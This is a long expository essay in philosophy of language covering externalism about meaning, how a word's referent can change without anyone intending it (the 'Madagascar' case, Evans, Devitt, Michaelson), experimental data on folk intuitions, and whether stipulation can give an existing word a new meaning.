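Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and he admitted that his concepts of the two were exactly the same. Yet his word "elm" applied to elms and his word "beech" to beeches. To show that nothing in his head explained this, he imagined a Twin Earth where people call beeches "elms" and elms "beeches". He concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head", because his exact duplicate there would say "elm" and mean beeches.

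Nobody has to wait for a scientific discovery here, because plenty of people on both planets can already tell the trees apart. Similarly, someone buying a gold ring needs the word "gold", but she doesn't need to know how to test for gold, because a jeweller can do that for her. The community as a whole has the ability, and all its members can use the word. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. In *Meaning and reference*, Putnam (1973) had proposed that every linguistic community has at least some words like this.

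An individual speaker does need to know what Putnam called the stereotype, the conventional idea of what a typical member of a kind is like. The stereotype of a tiger includes stripes, and a person who did not know that tigers are supposed to be striped would hardly count as knowing the word. The stereotype need not be true of every tiger, since an albino tiger is still a tiger. The stereotype of an elm may be only that it is a common deciduous tree, and the same is true of a beech. Stereotypes therefore help explain what it takes to understand a word, but they do not determine its extension.

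### Arthritis

Water, elms and gold are natural kinds, whose members share an underlying nature that people can investigate. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, used the word "arthritis", whose application depends more on convention. In his example, a patient has many true beliefs about his arthritis, including that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

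Burge then changes only the community. The patient has the same body, the same pains and the same history of hearing and saying words, but doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh. His word refers to that wider group, so he is right when he says "I have arthritis in my thigh". Burge concludes that the patient's beliefs differ too. In the second case, the patient probably has no beliefs about arthritis, because no word he knows means arthritis and it is hard to see how else he could have picked up the idea.

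Philosophers disagree about where to locate meaning in this case. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Burge's essay collection *Foundations of Mind* rejects Putnam's slogan and holds that meanings are in the head, although facts outside the head help determine which meanings they are. On either view, the word refers to different conditions in the two communities.

### What the examples establish

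The examples support externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. We can write R(s, c, w) for the referent of a speaker's word, where s is her internal state, c is her connection to other speakers and w is her physical surroundings. Two claims follow:

R(s, c, w) and R(s, c′, w′) can differ

R(s, c, w) and R(s′, c, w) can be the same, even though s and s′ differ

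Oscar and his counterpart illustrate the upper line, since they share an internal state but refer to different liquids. Burge's patient illustrates the lower line. After seeing the doctor, he has different beliefs and expectations and would no longer call the pain in his thigh "arthritis", but the word refers to the same disease as before. Similarly, a course on trees would have changed Putnam's concept of an elm but not what "elm" referred to.

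The speaker's internal state still matters to reference. The man with the aardvark differs from other users of "Napoleon" in what he intends, and his intention is part of his internal state. Externalism implies only that we cannot tell whether the referent has changed just from whether the speaker's internal state has changed.

### Whether speakers must defer

Many philosophers explain the community's role by saying that speakers defer to others, letting other people settle what their words refer to. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, argue that externalists should drop this idea. They point out that neither Putnam nor Burge used the word "deference" in the papers that supposedly introduced it. When Putnam wrote of relying on people who can recognise gold, he was explaining how we find out whether something is gold. We rely on doctors to learn about arthritis in the same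 way, and this reliance need not affect what "arthritis" refers to.

Identifying the relevant experts is also hard. A leading arthritis specialist who speaks only Mandarin has no influence on the English word "arthritis". An English-speaking specialist might misunderstand the word and apply it too widely. If we count only the specialists who use the word correctly, something other than their usage must already have determined what correct use is. Speakers also don't need to defer to anyone in particular. A man who thinks that religious gurus are the experts on joint disease, or who refuses on principle to listen to doctors, can still complain about his arthritis.

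Cappelen and Deutsch raise the same kind of objection to Kripke's requirement that a borrower intend to preserve the reference. Their character Alfred is an anarchist who has read Kripke and trained himself never to form this intention. He asks his neighbour about the noise at night and hears that the family has a new baby, Alpha. Later he says, "I wish Alpha wouldn't scream so much," and he seems to be talking about the baby. Another character never intends to preserve reference because he believes there is no such thing, but he too uses names successfully. Kripke had argued that speakers can refer to Gödel despite being ignorant or wrong about him, and Cappelen and Deutsch think that speakers can be equally wrong about reference itself and still refer.

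A defender of Kripke can reply that the intention Kripke requires is much simpler than the one Alfred rejects. Alfred wants to complain about the child his neighbour mentioned, so he uses the name the neighbour used for her. That may be all the intention he needs, whatever he says about his policy. A person who has never heard of grammar can still intend to ask a question. Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye, who defend deference, concede that it sounds too intellectual when described as recognising how other people use a word and wanting to match them.

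The defender might instead say that deference is a kind of behaviour, such as accepting correction. Cappelen and Deutsch answer that Alfred could refuse to do this too, and would find other ways to get by. This answer is less convincing without an account of those other ways. Suppose Alfred learned that the baby was called Beth and that Alpha was the family's dog, but kept calling the baby "Alpha" without caring what the neighbours meant. It would be doubtful whether he was still using the name they had given him.

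The aardvark case seems to support Kripke, because the owner doesn't intend to preserve the reference of "Napoleon" and his use of the name has a new referent. But Cappelen and Deutsch can explain the case by what he does intend, which is to name his pet. On their view, an intention to rename may sometimes break the link, but an ordinary speaker needs no special intention to maintain it. A defender of Kripke could accept most of this by treating deference as what speakers do unless they decide otherwise. Both sides would still have to say which intentions are enough to break the link, because the men who mistook Smith for Jones intended to talk about the man they saw, and "Jones" did not become a name for Smith.

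## How a word's referent changes when nobody intends it

A man who names his aardvark "Napoleon" knows he is using the name for something new, but "Madagascar" seems to have gained a new referent even though everyone who passed it on was trying to keep the old one. Gareth Evans used the "Madagascar" example in *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973) against the causal-historical view, which holds that a name keeps the referent it was given at its baptism as long as later users intend to preserve it.

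### Madagascar and the switched babies

Evans found the story in Isaac Taylor's *Names and Their History* (1898). Taylor wrote that the name of part of the African mainland passed to the island because Marco Polo misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab sailors. John Burgess traces the more complicated real history in *Madagascar revisited* (2014) and suggests that the decisive shift happened in the sixteenth century, long after Polo's death.

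In *The Vagaries of Reference*, Michaelson (2022) uses a simplified version of the Madagascar case. Polo intends to use "Madagascar" for whatever the sailors used it for. He never sees the place, but he comes to believe that it is an island and says so in his *Travels*. European mapmakers therefore draw a large island off the east coast of Africa and label it "Madagascar". In about 1500 the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias, blown off course, comes upon a large island, takes it for the one on his map and calls it "Madagascar".

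Nobody in this story decides to give the island a new name, and everyone who learns the name intends to use it as others do. If a baptism followed by such intentions were enough to fix the referent, "Madagascar" would still refer to part of the mainland, and atlases that label the island "Madagascar" would be wrong.

Evans also imagined two mothers who name their babies shortly before someone accidentally swaps them. One grows up as "Jack" because a mother gave that name to the other baby. On the causal-historical view, whenever his wife and friends said "Jack", they would be talking about the other man, whom they may never have met. It seems much more likely that they are talking about the man they know.

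In another of Evans's examples, a man in a pub overhears a conversation about someone called Louis and joins in. The others are discussing Louis XIII of France, and Evans agreed with Kripke that the newcomer is talking about the king too. Years later, the man has forgotten the conversation and, through some confusion, connects the name with a basketball player. Evans denied that the old conversation could still make him refer to the king. He concluded that the process that gives a word its meaning must also maintain that meaning, and may give the word a different one if circumstances change.

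### Kripke's answer

Kripke briefly discussed "Madagascar" in the addenda to *Naming and Necessity*. He suggested that a present intention to refer to the island overrides the earlier intention to preserve the name's reference, and that the social character of naming matters here. He admitted that the problem needed "more apparatus" than he had developed and left it for later work.

In *The Problem of Reference Change*, Noonan quotes a fuller answer from a discussion published in 1974. Kripke compared the case to the men who mistake Smith for Jones. They have a general intention to use "Jones" for its usual bearer and a specific intention to talk about the man they can see, and they believe that these are the same man. A single mistake like this does not change what the name refers to. But if a whole community keeps making the same mistake, its members form a new general intention to use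 the name for the thing they have been talking about. Tracing the chain back past that point is then a mistake. Kripke thought this could happen because people use names to communicate. They usually need to keep the referent fixed while their beliefs vary, but once they all call the island "Madagascar", they need the name to talk about the island.

Michael Dummett thought that Kripke could allow for unintended changes of reference only by making his account trivial. His example was "Tarock", which Germans once used for a game played with the Tarot pack and now use for a different card game. The change may have been inadvertent. If intending to preserve a name's reference is enough to preserve it, an inadvertent change is impossible. If the intention must also succeed, the account amounts only to the claim that a name keeps its referent when speakers succeed in keeping it. Kripke replied that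 speakers in these cases have conflicting intentions and may pass on only one of them. This makes the account less trivial, but he did not explain how widespread or habitual a mistake must become before it changes the referent.

Noonan asks why "Gödel" does not change in the same way, since Kripke's ill-informed speaker wants to talk about whoever proved the theorem, who in Kripke's story is Schmidt. Noonan reports Burgess's answer that later users of "Madagascar" had direct or indirect contact with the island, while this speaker has had no contact with Schmidt. They intended to talk about a particular island, whereas he intends only to talk about whoever proved the theorem. Noonan objects that contact can't be essential, because Kripke himself allows a baptiser to fix a name's reference by description alone. But a baptiser decides to use the name for whatever fits her description, and the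 speaker in the Gödel story has made no such decision.

### The causal source view

Evans thought that Kripke was right to look for a causal relation but had chosen the wrong one. On Evans's view, a name refers to the dominant source of the information its users associate with it, meaning the thing that most of that information, or the most important part of it, comes from. Most of what people now believe about Madagascar comes from the island, through the reports of people who have been there, so the name refers to the island.

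Evans's account gives information a role in reference, as descriptivism does, but the information doesn't have to be true. A biography full of mistakes is about the person it derives from, even if somebody else fits it better. Evans compared this to sight. We see the object that causes our visual experience, not some distant object that happens to match it more closely.

A source's dominance depends on more than how much information comes from it. Evans imagined that an impostor replaced Napoleon while Napoleon was still an unknown officer, and then rose to power. If we discovered this, we would say that Napoleon had once impersonated an unknown officer, because the person we know about is the one who became famous. If the impostor had taken over only at the end of Napoleon's career, we would say that Napoleon did not fight at Waterloo.

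Noonan points out that Evans tests for dominance by asking how speakers would react to the facts. A descriptivist could use the same test to decide which of a name's descriptions count most, and could include causal descriptions such as "the person these reports come from". The two theories would then always give the same results. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that Evans had an alternative to every form of descriptivism. It matters less for the question of when reference changes, since on both theories a word could change its referent without anyone intending it.

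Devitt developed a similar view in *Designation* (1981). In his view, a name's reference depends especially on groundings, which are occasions when someone applies the name to a thing she is perceiving. The baptism is the first grounding, and later encounters with the thing ground the name in it again. Philosophers call this repetition multiple grounding. When Dias says "Madagascar" while looking at the island, he grounds the name in the island. One grounding in the wrong thing has little effect on a well-established name, but the referent will eventually change if enough speakers ground it in that thing too.

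### Between the old referent and the new one

Evans described the change in more detail in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Suppose a community knows a man by name, and another man takes his place without anyone noticing. At first the name still refers to the original man. As people gather information about the newcomer and mix it with what they already know, the name stops referring to anyone. It clearly refers to the newcomer only when they have lost all the information that came from the original man. Evans thought this would rarely happen, because people pass on stories about the original man even to those who never knew him.

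His earlier example of a youth nicknamed "Turnip" shows how this might work. Turnip leaves his village. Many years later a hermit arrives, and some old villagers wrongly take him for Turnip. If they learned the truth, they would agree that the hermit isn't Turnip. After they die, the younger villagers may know the name only as the hermit's, and it will then refer to him. But if the stories about the youth are important enough to them, it may still refer to the youth.

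It seems too strong to say that a name in the middle of such a change has no referent. If it had none, the villagers would not be saying something true even when they said that Turnip was a human being. Hartry Field's 1973 notion of partial reference avoids this result. His example was the word "mass" in Newton's physics. Newton's followers believed that a single quantity was equal to momentum divided by velocity and was also the same for every observer. According to relativity theory, no quantity has both properties, but relativistic mass has the first and rest mass has the second. Field proposed that Newton's word partially referred to each.

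If a name N partially refers to x and to y, a sentence containing N is

true, if it is true when N stands for x and also when N stands for y

false, if it is false in both cases

neither true nor false, if it is true in one case and false in the other

Under these rules, "Turnip is a human being" is true throughout the change, while "Turnip was born in this village" may be neither true nor false for a time. Michaelson notes that Devitt's account also includes a period of indeterminacy before the switch. Partial reference suits such an account because groundings in the new thing build up gradually, and a name can begin to refer to the new thing before it stops referring to the old one.

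### Baptisms that nobody intends

Michaelson defends the claim that a name's reference depends on a chain of uses going back to a baptism. He argues that someone can baptise a thing without meaning to, and that Dias probably did this when he called the island "Madagascar". Accidental baptisms are hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes, since the speaker has the same intentions in both.

Michaelson argues that whether a use of a name is a mistake or a baptism depends on what happens afterwards, a view he calls Futurism. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" count as the first scat singing partly because other singers took up the style. Similarly, Dias's use of "Madagascar" was a baptism because it was the first significant step towards a lasting practice of using the name for the island. If nobody had followed him, he would only have made a mistake.

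One advantage of Futurism is that it does not have to weigh old uses of a name against new ones. Devitt has to say how much the earlier uses count, and how much extra weight a speaker's perception of the island gives to her use of the name. His view also implies that Dias's crew could spend months on the island and still be saying false things about the mainland whenever they said "Madagascar". A drawback of Futurism is that a word's present referent can depend on the future, so speakers may be unable to find out what they are referring to. Michaelson accepts that many people will find this counterintuitive. He also leaves open when the older use of a name ends.

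Other philosophers have revised the causal-historical view differently. Wulfemeyer's *Reference-Shifting on a Causal-Historical Account* (2017) keeps the historical chain but rejects the claim that later speakers defer to earlier ones. Santambrogio's *Did Madagascar undergo a change in referent?* argues that Polo and his readers created a new name that sounded like the old one, so no name changed its referent. Santambrogio's evidence is that we can truly say "Madagascar is not Madagascar", using the word first for the mainland region and then for the island. It would be very odd if a single name changed its referent mid-sentence.

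This may be the right way to count names. But people who thought they were repeating an old name still ended up referring to something else, so Santambrogio also has to explain how that could happen and when it did.

### Forty years on Twin Earth

In *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Koch and Wiegmann (2022) tested whether ordinary speakers agree that reference can change in this way. They ran two preregistered experiments, recording their predictions and main measure in advance. For each experiment, they recruited 200 native English speakers online.

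In pilot studies, some people called a statement true merely because the speaker believed it, or judged it by how we use words today. Koch and Wiegmann therefore began with a training stage. In one exercise, a shopper tells a friend that tomatoes are on special offer, not knowing that the offer has just ended. In another, a servant in 1612 describes sliced tomatoes and onions as a salad, at a time when "salad" applied only to green leaves. Participants had three attempts to answer all the questions correctly. About three-quarters passed and went on to the experiment.

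The first experiment used Putnam's Twin Earth, where the liquid XYZ takes the place of water. In 1750 a group of people from Earth find themselves there. One of them, Mary, points to a pond and says there is water in it. Participants judged whether her statement was true, then read one of two continuations. In one, the group spends forty years drinking the liquid, cooking with it and calling it "water". In the other, the group falls asleep and wakes forty years later, having hardly used the word. Mary then returns to the pond, or wakes beside it, and makes the same statement. Nobody in either story knows what the liquid is made of or intends to use the word differently.

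The second experiment used the same story, but with "salt" and a white crystalline substance in a cave. Koch and Wiegmann counted a participant as reporting a change of reference if she judged the statement false at the time of arrival but true forty years later.

| Word and how often the group used it | "True" on arrival | "True" after 40 years | Reported a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "water", hardly ever | 13% | 11% | 2% |
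| "water", regularly | 16% | 40% | 32% |
| "salt", hardly ever | 12% | 16% | 9% |
| "salt", regularly | 19% | 53% | 47% |

The difference between regular and rare use was statistically significant for both words (p < .001). Asking about the same statement twice might encourage people to change their answer. When Koch and Wiegmann asked only once, after the forty years, the effect was weaker but still significant.

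The participants' first answers mostly support externalism. More than 80% in every group said the statement was false on arrival, although the substance looked just like water or salt and the speaker had every reason to believe what she said. Their later answers are harder to reconcile with the view that a baptism and an intention to preserve a word's reference are always enough to preserve it, because the settlers had both. They are less of a problem for Kripke's fuller answer, since he allowed a community's new habit to override its older intention.

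Fewer than half of the participants reported a change, even after forty years of regular use. Koch and Wiegmann argue that this is compatible with the causal source view, because the settlers grew up on Earth and would still remember its water and salt. On Evans's account, the words might not yet have a clear new referent. This is a fair reading of Evans, but it makes his view hard to test, because the view does not predict what proportion of people should report a change at any given time. It does predict that regular use makes a change more likely, and the experiments support this.

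Koch and Wiegmann also ran a follow-up with the story in which the settlers use "salt" regularly. This time 45% reported a change. The researchers asked those who had called the statement false both times whether it would always be false or would eventually become true if people kept living there much longer. Of these, 28% said it would eventually become true. Altogether, 61% of the answers fitted the causal source view and 39% fitted the causal-historical view.

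The wording of the stories may have influenced the results. In the version with regular use, participants read that the settlers keep using the word "to refer to" the new substance and that doing so has become common practice. The version in which the settlers sleep omits this. Some participants may have accepted the description without thinking about whether reference had changed. The experiments would be stronger evidence if the story described only what the settlers did and said.

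Direct questions about reference gave different results. About half of the participants said that the speaker, on arrival, was referring to XYZ or to both substances, although most of them had called the statement false. Koch and Wiegmann suggest that some were answering about speaker's reference, because the training had covered truth but not reference. They had chosen the questions about truth as their main measure in advance because, in their view, judging whether a statement is true draws on a person's understanding of the word itself, not on her opinions about how reference works.

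### How long a change takes and whether anyone would notice

Tyler Burge discussed a similar case in 1988. Suppose someone moves to Twin Earth without knowing it and stays there. If externalism is right, her word "water" will eventually refer to the liquid around her, and her thoughts will be about it too. Philosophers call this slow switching. Michaelson, following Burge, says the usual view is that it would take her "quite some time" to stop talking about the old place or substance and start talking about the new one. Philosophers have not agreed on how long, and the time probably varies from word to word.

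She would not notice the change by reflecting on her own thoughts. The liquid looks the same to her, and she would sincerely say that "water" means what she has always meant by it. Burge argued that she can still know what she is thinking. When she thinks "I am thinking that water is wet", the thought she is reporting is part of her report, so she can't report the wrong one. But this doesn't help her compare what she means now with what she meant ten years ago.

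Paul Boghossian argued in 1989 that this is a serious problem. Suppose she learns that she has been switched at some time, but not when. She cannot tell by reflection whether she was thinking about water or the other liquid last year. If she knew last year which liquid she was thinking about, and has forgotten nothing, she should still know. Boghossian suggested that she may never have known. Peter Ludlow replied that an externalist should expect the content of her memories to change with her surroundings, so she could lose the knowledge without forgetting anything in the ordinary sense. He also argued that slow switching is common in real life, because people often move between communities that use the same word differently.

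On all these views, a speaker's feeling that she still means the same thing is poor evidence that the referent has stayed the same. She would need other evidence, such as the history of the word, which Taylor examined for "Madagascar", or a chemical analysis of a sample of the liquid.

### Changes within minutes

On the causal source view, a familiar word is unlikely to change its referent unnoticed within a few minutes. An adult has learned about water over many years, and a short conversation about another liquid would add very little to that knowledge. Devitt's groundings make such a change unlikely too, because a few mistaken uses would not outweigh the thousands of occasions on which that adult and other people have correctly called water "water".

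A name may keep its referent even when a speaker has only just learned it and applies it to the wrong person. Suppose a guest at a party hears that someone called Beth is coming, mistakes another woman for her, and talks to that woman all evening. By the end, almost everything the guest associates with "Beth" comes from the other woman, who might therefore seem to be the dominant source. But if the guest discovered the mistake, she would probably say, "So that wasn't Beth." By Evans's own test, this suggests that the name had not changed its referent, even in the guest's own use.

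Futurism allows one remark to start a new use of a name, but only if other people take it up. If nobody uses the name that way after the conversation ends, the speaker has simply made a mistake. Michaelson also prefers to say that a confused speaker such as Dias takes part in the old practice and the new one at once, so there may be no simple answer to what his word refers to.

Santambrogio argues that a name can gain a new referent in two remarks. One person sees Smith, takes him for Jones and says that Jones is raking the leaves. Her companion recognises Smith but doesn't bother to correct her, and replies that Jones looks tired. Santambrogio claims that "Jones" now semantically refers to Smith in the small community the two of them form, although the first remark is still false. If both had mistaken Smith for Jones, the name would still refer to Jones.

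This account of what the mistaken speaker means is doubtful. If she went closer and recognised Smith, she would say she had been wrong about who was raking the leaves, so she still seems to be using "Jones" as Jones's name. Her companion may be going along with her mistake. Even if Santambrogio is right, the companion knows that he is using the name for somebody else, so at least one of them is aware of the change.

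## Whether a speaker can give an existing word a new meaning for one conversation

A speaker can announce a new meaning for an existing word without waiting for usage to change. For example, a lecturer can say, "In this talk, 'fish' will include whales," and her audience will usually go along with it. This differs from a first baptism because "fish" already has a referent. Philosophers disagree about whether the lecturer has changed what the word refers to, even temporarily, or has only told people how to interpret her.

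### Humpty Dumpty

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871), Humpty Dumpty says to Alice, "There's glory for you!" and then explains that by "glory" he meant a nice knock-down argument. When Alice objects that the word doesn't mean that, he replies that a word means "just what I choose it to mean". Philosophers usually treat this as a mistake. McDonald notes in *The return of Humpty Dumpty* that judges do too, as in the British case *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1942), and that most people who discuss Humpty Dumpty agree that changing a word's meaning takes a group effort.

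His view has some appeal because, as teaching material from The Open University points out, words do not have their meanings intrinsically, and "dog" might have meant what "cat" means. But it would have meant that because English speakers used it that way, and it doesn't follow that one speaker can give the word that meaning by choosing to.

MacKay (1968), in *Mr. Donnellan and Humpty Dumpty on referring*, accused Keith Donnellan of making Humpty Dumpty's mistake. Two years earlier, Donnellan had discussed a party guest who looks at a man with water in his glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" Donnellan held that she has still referred to him, because she was using the description only to draw attention to him. He called this a referential use of a description. In an attributive use, the speaker means whoever fits the description. MacKay denied that referential uses count as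 referring at all, as Woodfield explains in *On Referring Referentially*. If the guest's intention can outweigh the meaning of her words, it is hard to see what stops her from referring to anything she likes with any words she likes.

Donnellan replied that a speaker's intentions have limits. A person who knows she can't fly may flap her arms, but she can't intend to take off. Similarly, a speaker can't intend to mean something by her words unless she believes her audience will interpret them that way. Humpty Dumpty had no reason to expect Alice to guess what he had in mind, so he could not have meant it. Donnellan added that if he ended his own reply to MacKay with "There's glory for you", his readers would understand him, and he would have meant a nice knock-down argument. The English word "glory" would be the same as ever, but his readers would know from the earlier discussion how to take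 it. A speaker who explicitly stipulates a meaning deliberately gives her audience this kind of guidance.

Donnellan's limit depends on what the speaker believes, so it does not restrict a speaker with strange beliefs. If Humpty Dumpty had sincerely expected Alice to understand him, he could have meant "a knock-down argument" by "glory". Devitt goes further in *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions* (2020) and denies any such constraint on what a speaker can intend to communicate.

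### Kripke's reply to Donnellan

Kripke answered Donnellan in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* by distinguishing speaker's reference from semantic reference. When the guest says "the man drinking a martini", the man with the water is the speaker's referent but not the semantic referent of the phrase. On this view, MacKay and Donnellan are both partly right, since the guest's intention determines whom she is talking about but does not change what her words refer to.

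*Semantics & pragmatics* (Speaks 2005) outlines an argument by Kripke that uses an imaginary stipulation. Bertrand Russell held that "Her husband is kind to her" is true only if exactly one man is her husband and he is kind to her. A speaker might say this about a man who is kind to her but is her lover, not her husband. Donnellan thought that Russell's theory overlooked uses like this. Kripke imagined a community that stipulates that its descriptions work exactly as Russell said. Its members would still sometimes mistake a lover for a husband and say "her husband" to talk about him. Since this would happen even if Russell's theory were correct, it is no evidence against the theory.

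By the same reasoning, the lecturer's audience might understand that she is talking about whales even though her word "fish" still does not refer to them. But she knows that whales are not fish in ordinary English, so Kripke's definition of speaker's reference does not cover her, just as it does not cover the man who calls Smith "Jones" as a joke. Either her announcement has changed what "fish" refers to, or we need a broader notion of speaker's reference. Philosophers who doubt the power of stipulation generally use one on which a speaker refers to whatever she is using the word to communicate about.

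### Cappelen and Deutsch on control

Most of the recent debate is about conceptual engineering, the practice of trying to improve our concepts or the meanings of our words. In 2000, for example, Sally Haslanger proposed that we understand a woman, roughly, as a person who faces subordination because of perceived features that indicate a female role in reproduction. Herman Cappelen supports conceptual engineering, but in *Fixing Language* (2018) he argued that we have very little control over what words mean. A word's meaning depends on many things, including how people have used it in the past, which nobody can change. We also can't tell exactly how these factors combine.

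A court can rule that a word such as "person" applies to corporations, which may seem to change the word's meaning. Peet (2023), in *Deciding What We Mean*, quotes Cappelen's reply that the court has only forced certain people to misinterpret sentences containing "person", and that the US Supreme Court can no more change the word's meaning than Cappelen himself can. Peet agrees that no court can change how more than a billion English speakers use a word. But he points out that each of us belongs to many linguistic communities of different sizes, and that a stipulation can change how the members of a small one expect each other to use a word.

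Deutsch (2020), in *Speaker's reference, stipulation, and a dilemma for conceptual engineers*, applies a similar argument to a single conversation. If he tells you that for the next minute he will use "dog" to mean cats, and then says "Dogs purr", you would be right to take him to be talking about cats. But he is also saying something about dogs, because he is still speaking English, where "dog" refers to dogs. He concludes that he has changed what he speaker-means by the word, but not its semantic meaning, even for a minute. If he published a paper declaring that "dog" would mean cats for all time, and gained loyal followers, they too would only be speaker-referring to cats.

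The semantic meaning of a word can change. "Meat," for example, once meant food in general. Deutsch does not deny this, but he claims that a stipulation is not enough to change the meaning of an existing word, and that nobody knows what else it would take, including how many people would have to follow the stipulation and for how long.

He uses this to pose a dilemma for conceptual engineers, who may be either introducing new words or revising existing ones. Introducing new words is easy. Jennifer Nado stipulated that a "brollop" is a desk chair with five legs, and "Brollops are chairs" was true from then on. But philosophers have always coined technical terms, so the method isn't new. If conceptual engineers instead want to change the semantic meanings of existing words, they can't say how to do it, and if they only want to change what some speakers mean by a word, success is trivial. On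 this view, our lecturer's stipulation either fails to change the semantic meaning of "fish" or merely announces what she will speaker-mean by it.

Deutsch thinks the problem arises for any theory on which a word's meaning depends on more than speakers' intentions, not only for externalism. Externalists can explain how a word's referent changes, as that of "Madagascar" did. The problem also arises if a name refers to whatever fits the description that most of its users associate with it. A group could decide to use "Einstein" as a synonym for "the inventor of the atomic bomb", but the name's meaning would not change unless most users made the same association.

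Deutsch also allows that we can add a meaning to an existing word. People can stipulate that, for voter registration, an adult is anyone aged 18 or over, while "adult" keeps its ordinary meaning elsewhere. Deutsch regards this as much the same as coining a new term, so he doesn't think it helps conceptual engineers. But the example makes his verdict on "dog" less secure. If officials can add a sense of "adult" for certain purposes, it is unclear why two people can't add a sense of "dog" for one minute. Deutsch could say that the legal sense belongs to a lasting practice that many people share. But then the stipulation alone would not create the new sense, whereas he says that we can "simply stipulate" it.

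### Koch's reply

In *There is no dilemma for conceptual engineering*, Koch argues that Deutsch overlooks an option between changing English and changing what one person means. A conceptual engineer can try to persuade a group to use a word in a new way. Researchers in the same field need to understand one another, which is easier if they mean the same things by their key terms. Some meanings also serve their work better than others. Koch thinks that improving a whole group's speaker meaning is achievable and worthwhile.

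Koch also thinks that groups can deliberately change semantic meanings, though only over a long time. On the causal source view, people who keep using "cat" for dogs will gradually associate the word with information that comes from dogs, and it will eventually refer to dogs. Deutsch objects that nobody could be sure in advance that such a plan would work. The people following it might, for example, keep applying the word to the wrong things. Koch replies that we can't be sure of cutting carbon emissions or improving schools either, but we still try. He adds that if no change in use could ever change a word's meaning, however many people took part and however long it lasted, use and meaning would be unconnected.

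This is a good answer to Deutsch's general pessimism. But it offers little to a speaker who wants a new meaning for one conversation, because Koch accepts that stipulation alone can't change semantic meaning. On his account, the most she can do is get the group to share her speaker's meaning.

### What a stipulation changes

Peet thinks a stipulation does more than this. He stipulates that in his paper "fish" will mean creatures with fins that live in water, then considers the sentence "The only seafood I enjoy is fish." Whales fit his definition but are not fish in the ordinary sense. The hagfish, an eel-shaped animal, is a fish in the ordinary sense but does not fit the definition, because he treats it as having no fins.

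Suppose that the speaker likes cod and dislikes all shellfish. The stipulation then makes the following differences. (Peet describes the case where the speaker likes hagfish but not whale, and the opposite case follows from the same definition.)

| | Without the stipulation | With the stipulation |
|---|---|---|
| What the speaker asserts | That he enjoys no seafood except fish in the ordinary sense | That he enjoys no seafood except finned creatures that live in water |
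| If he likes hagfish but not whale | True | False, and a lie if he knows that he likes hagfish |
| If he likes whale but not hagfish | False, and a lie if he knows that he likes whale | True |
| The report "He said he doesn't like whale" | Accurate | Inaccurate |

The stipulation also affects how people outside the conversation can report what the speaker said. Suppose a reader of the paper tells somebody who has not seen it, "He said the only seafood he likes is fish." The reader has repeated the speaker's words but given the false impression that he dislikes whale, and the reader is responsible for that misunderstanding.

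A defender of Deutsch might say that these are just the effects of speaker's meaning. Peet replies that what a person asserts can differ from what they mean. In his example, Theo liked Sweden best on a tour of Scandinavia, but he often mixes up Sweden and Denmark, and he tells a friend that his favourite country was Denmark. He means that it was Sweden, but he has asserted that it was Denmark, which is false. If speaker's meaning determined what people assert, Theo would have said something true. On Peet's view, a successful stipulation changes what the speaker asserts, not only what he means.

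Deutsch could still say that someone who stipulates a new meaning for "fish" makes two statements, one with the stipulated meaning and one with the ordinary meaning. But then a speaker who knows he likes hagfish would have told a lie and a truth with the same sentence. It would be odd for him to defend himself by pointing to the true statement, since he had told everyone that he was not using "fish" in its ordinary sense. The example gives us some reason to think that a word can have a meaning on an occasion that is neither its English meaning nor just what the speaker has in mind.

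### Proposals, entitlements and commitments

Pinder (2019), in *Conceptual Engineering, Metasemantic Externalism and Speaker-Meaning*, bases his account of conceptual engineering on speaker's meaning. As Peet describes it, someone who stipulates a meaning for a word proposes that she and her audience use the word to speaker-mean that thing. Like Donnellan, Pinder thinks that what we can mean depends on what we can rationally intend. A speaker can't use "It's another beautiful day" to mean that Paris is in France, because she knows that nobody would work out that she meant this.

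In *On Stipulation*, Shields compares stipulation to changing the rules of a game. Suppose one of several friends playing cards says, "Let's stipulate that we skip someone's turn if they draw diamonds." If the others agree, they are all entitled to infer that anyone who draws a diamond misses a turn, and a player who refuses to miss one is open to criticism. Similarly, two people arguing about whether the film *Lincoln* is a documentary might stipulate that a documentary is any film that asserts or implies that the events it presents really happened. Once they agree, each can draw conclusions from this definition and neither can ignore it when it becomes inconvenient, so the one who denied that *Lincoln* was a documentary may have to admit that it is.

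Shields argues that a stipulation is a proposal rather than a command. A general can give orders to a private because of his rank, but anyone can propose a definition. The speaker has to show that the stipulation serves a purpose everyone shares, and the others can stop it from taking effect by refusing to accept it. It would make no sense to answer the card player with "That's false", because she isn't describing how they already play, but her friends can object that the rule would make the game depend too much on luck. According to Shields, even a book's author can't settle what a word means there just by declaring it, since an editor might point out that another definition would work better.

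Peet explains meaning through the responsibility speakers take on. When we assert something, we commit ourselves to it, and others can expect us to defend it and can criticise us if it is false. Peet argues that a word's meaning on a particular occasion is the use we have most reason to hold the speaker to. The reasons may include what she intended, how a typical listener would interpret her, how her community uses the word and what experts think. If she has clearly announced a different use, that is usually a much stronger reason than the others. Peet uses this to explain why one sentence can outweigh centuries of usage. The community's usage normally gives us good reason to hold her to a certain meaning, but her announcement greatly weakens that reason.

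Smit makes a related proposal in *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference and Public Reference*. To Kripke's notions of speaker's reference and semantic reference, he adds public reference, which is what the cues available at the time indicate the speaker is referring to. A stipulation is an unusually explicit cue. But Peet's account also allows for reasons unrelated to identifying the speaker's referent, and these matter in Peet's example of a stipulation that fails.

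### An audience that ignores the stipulation

Pinder illustrates stipulation with a short text about people who do not use social media. He uses "Luddite" for someone who opposes social media because of its effects on society, and "Traditionalist" for someone who simply prefers older ways of keeping in touch. He then says that the Luddite is reacting to the popularity of social media. Peet imagines that Pinder's readers are stubborn or inattentive, and take "Luddite" in its familiar sense of a person who opposes new technology. They would think Pinder had made a false claim about people who oppose new technology. Peet argues that they would be mistaken, because Pinder's claim was about people who oppose social media, and it was true.

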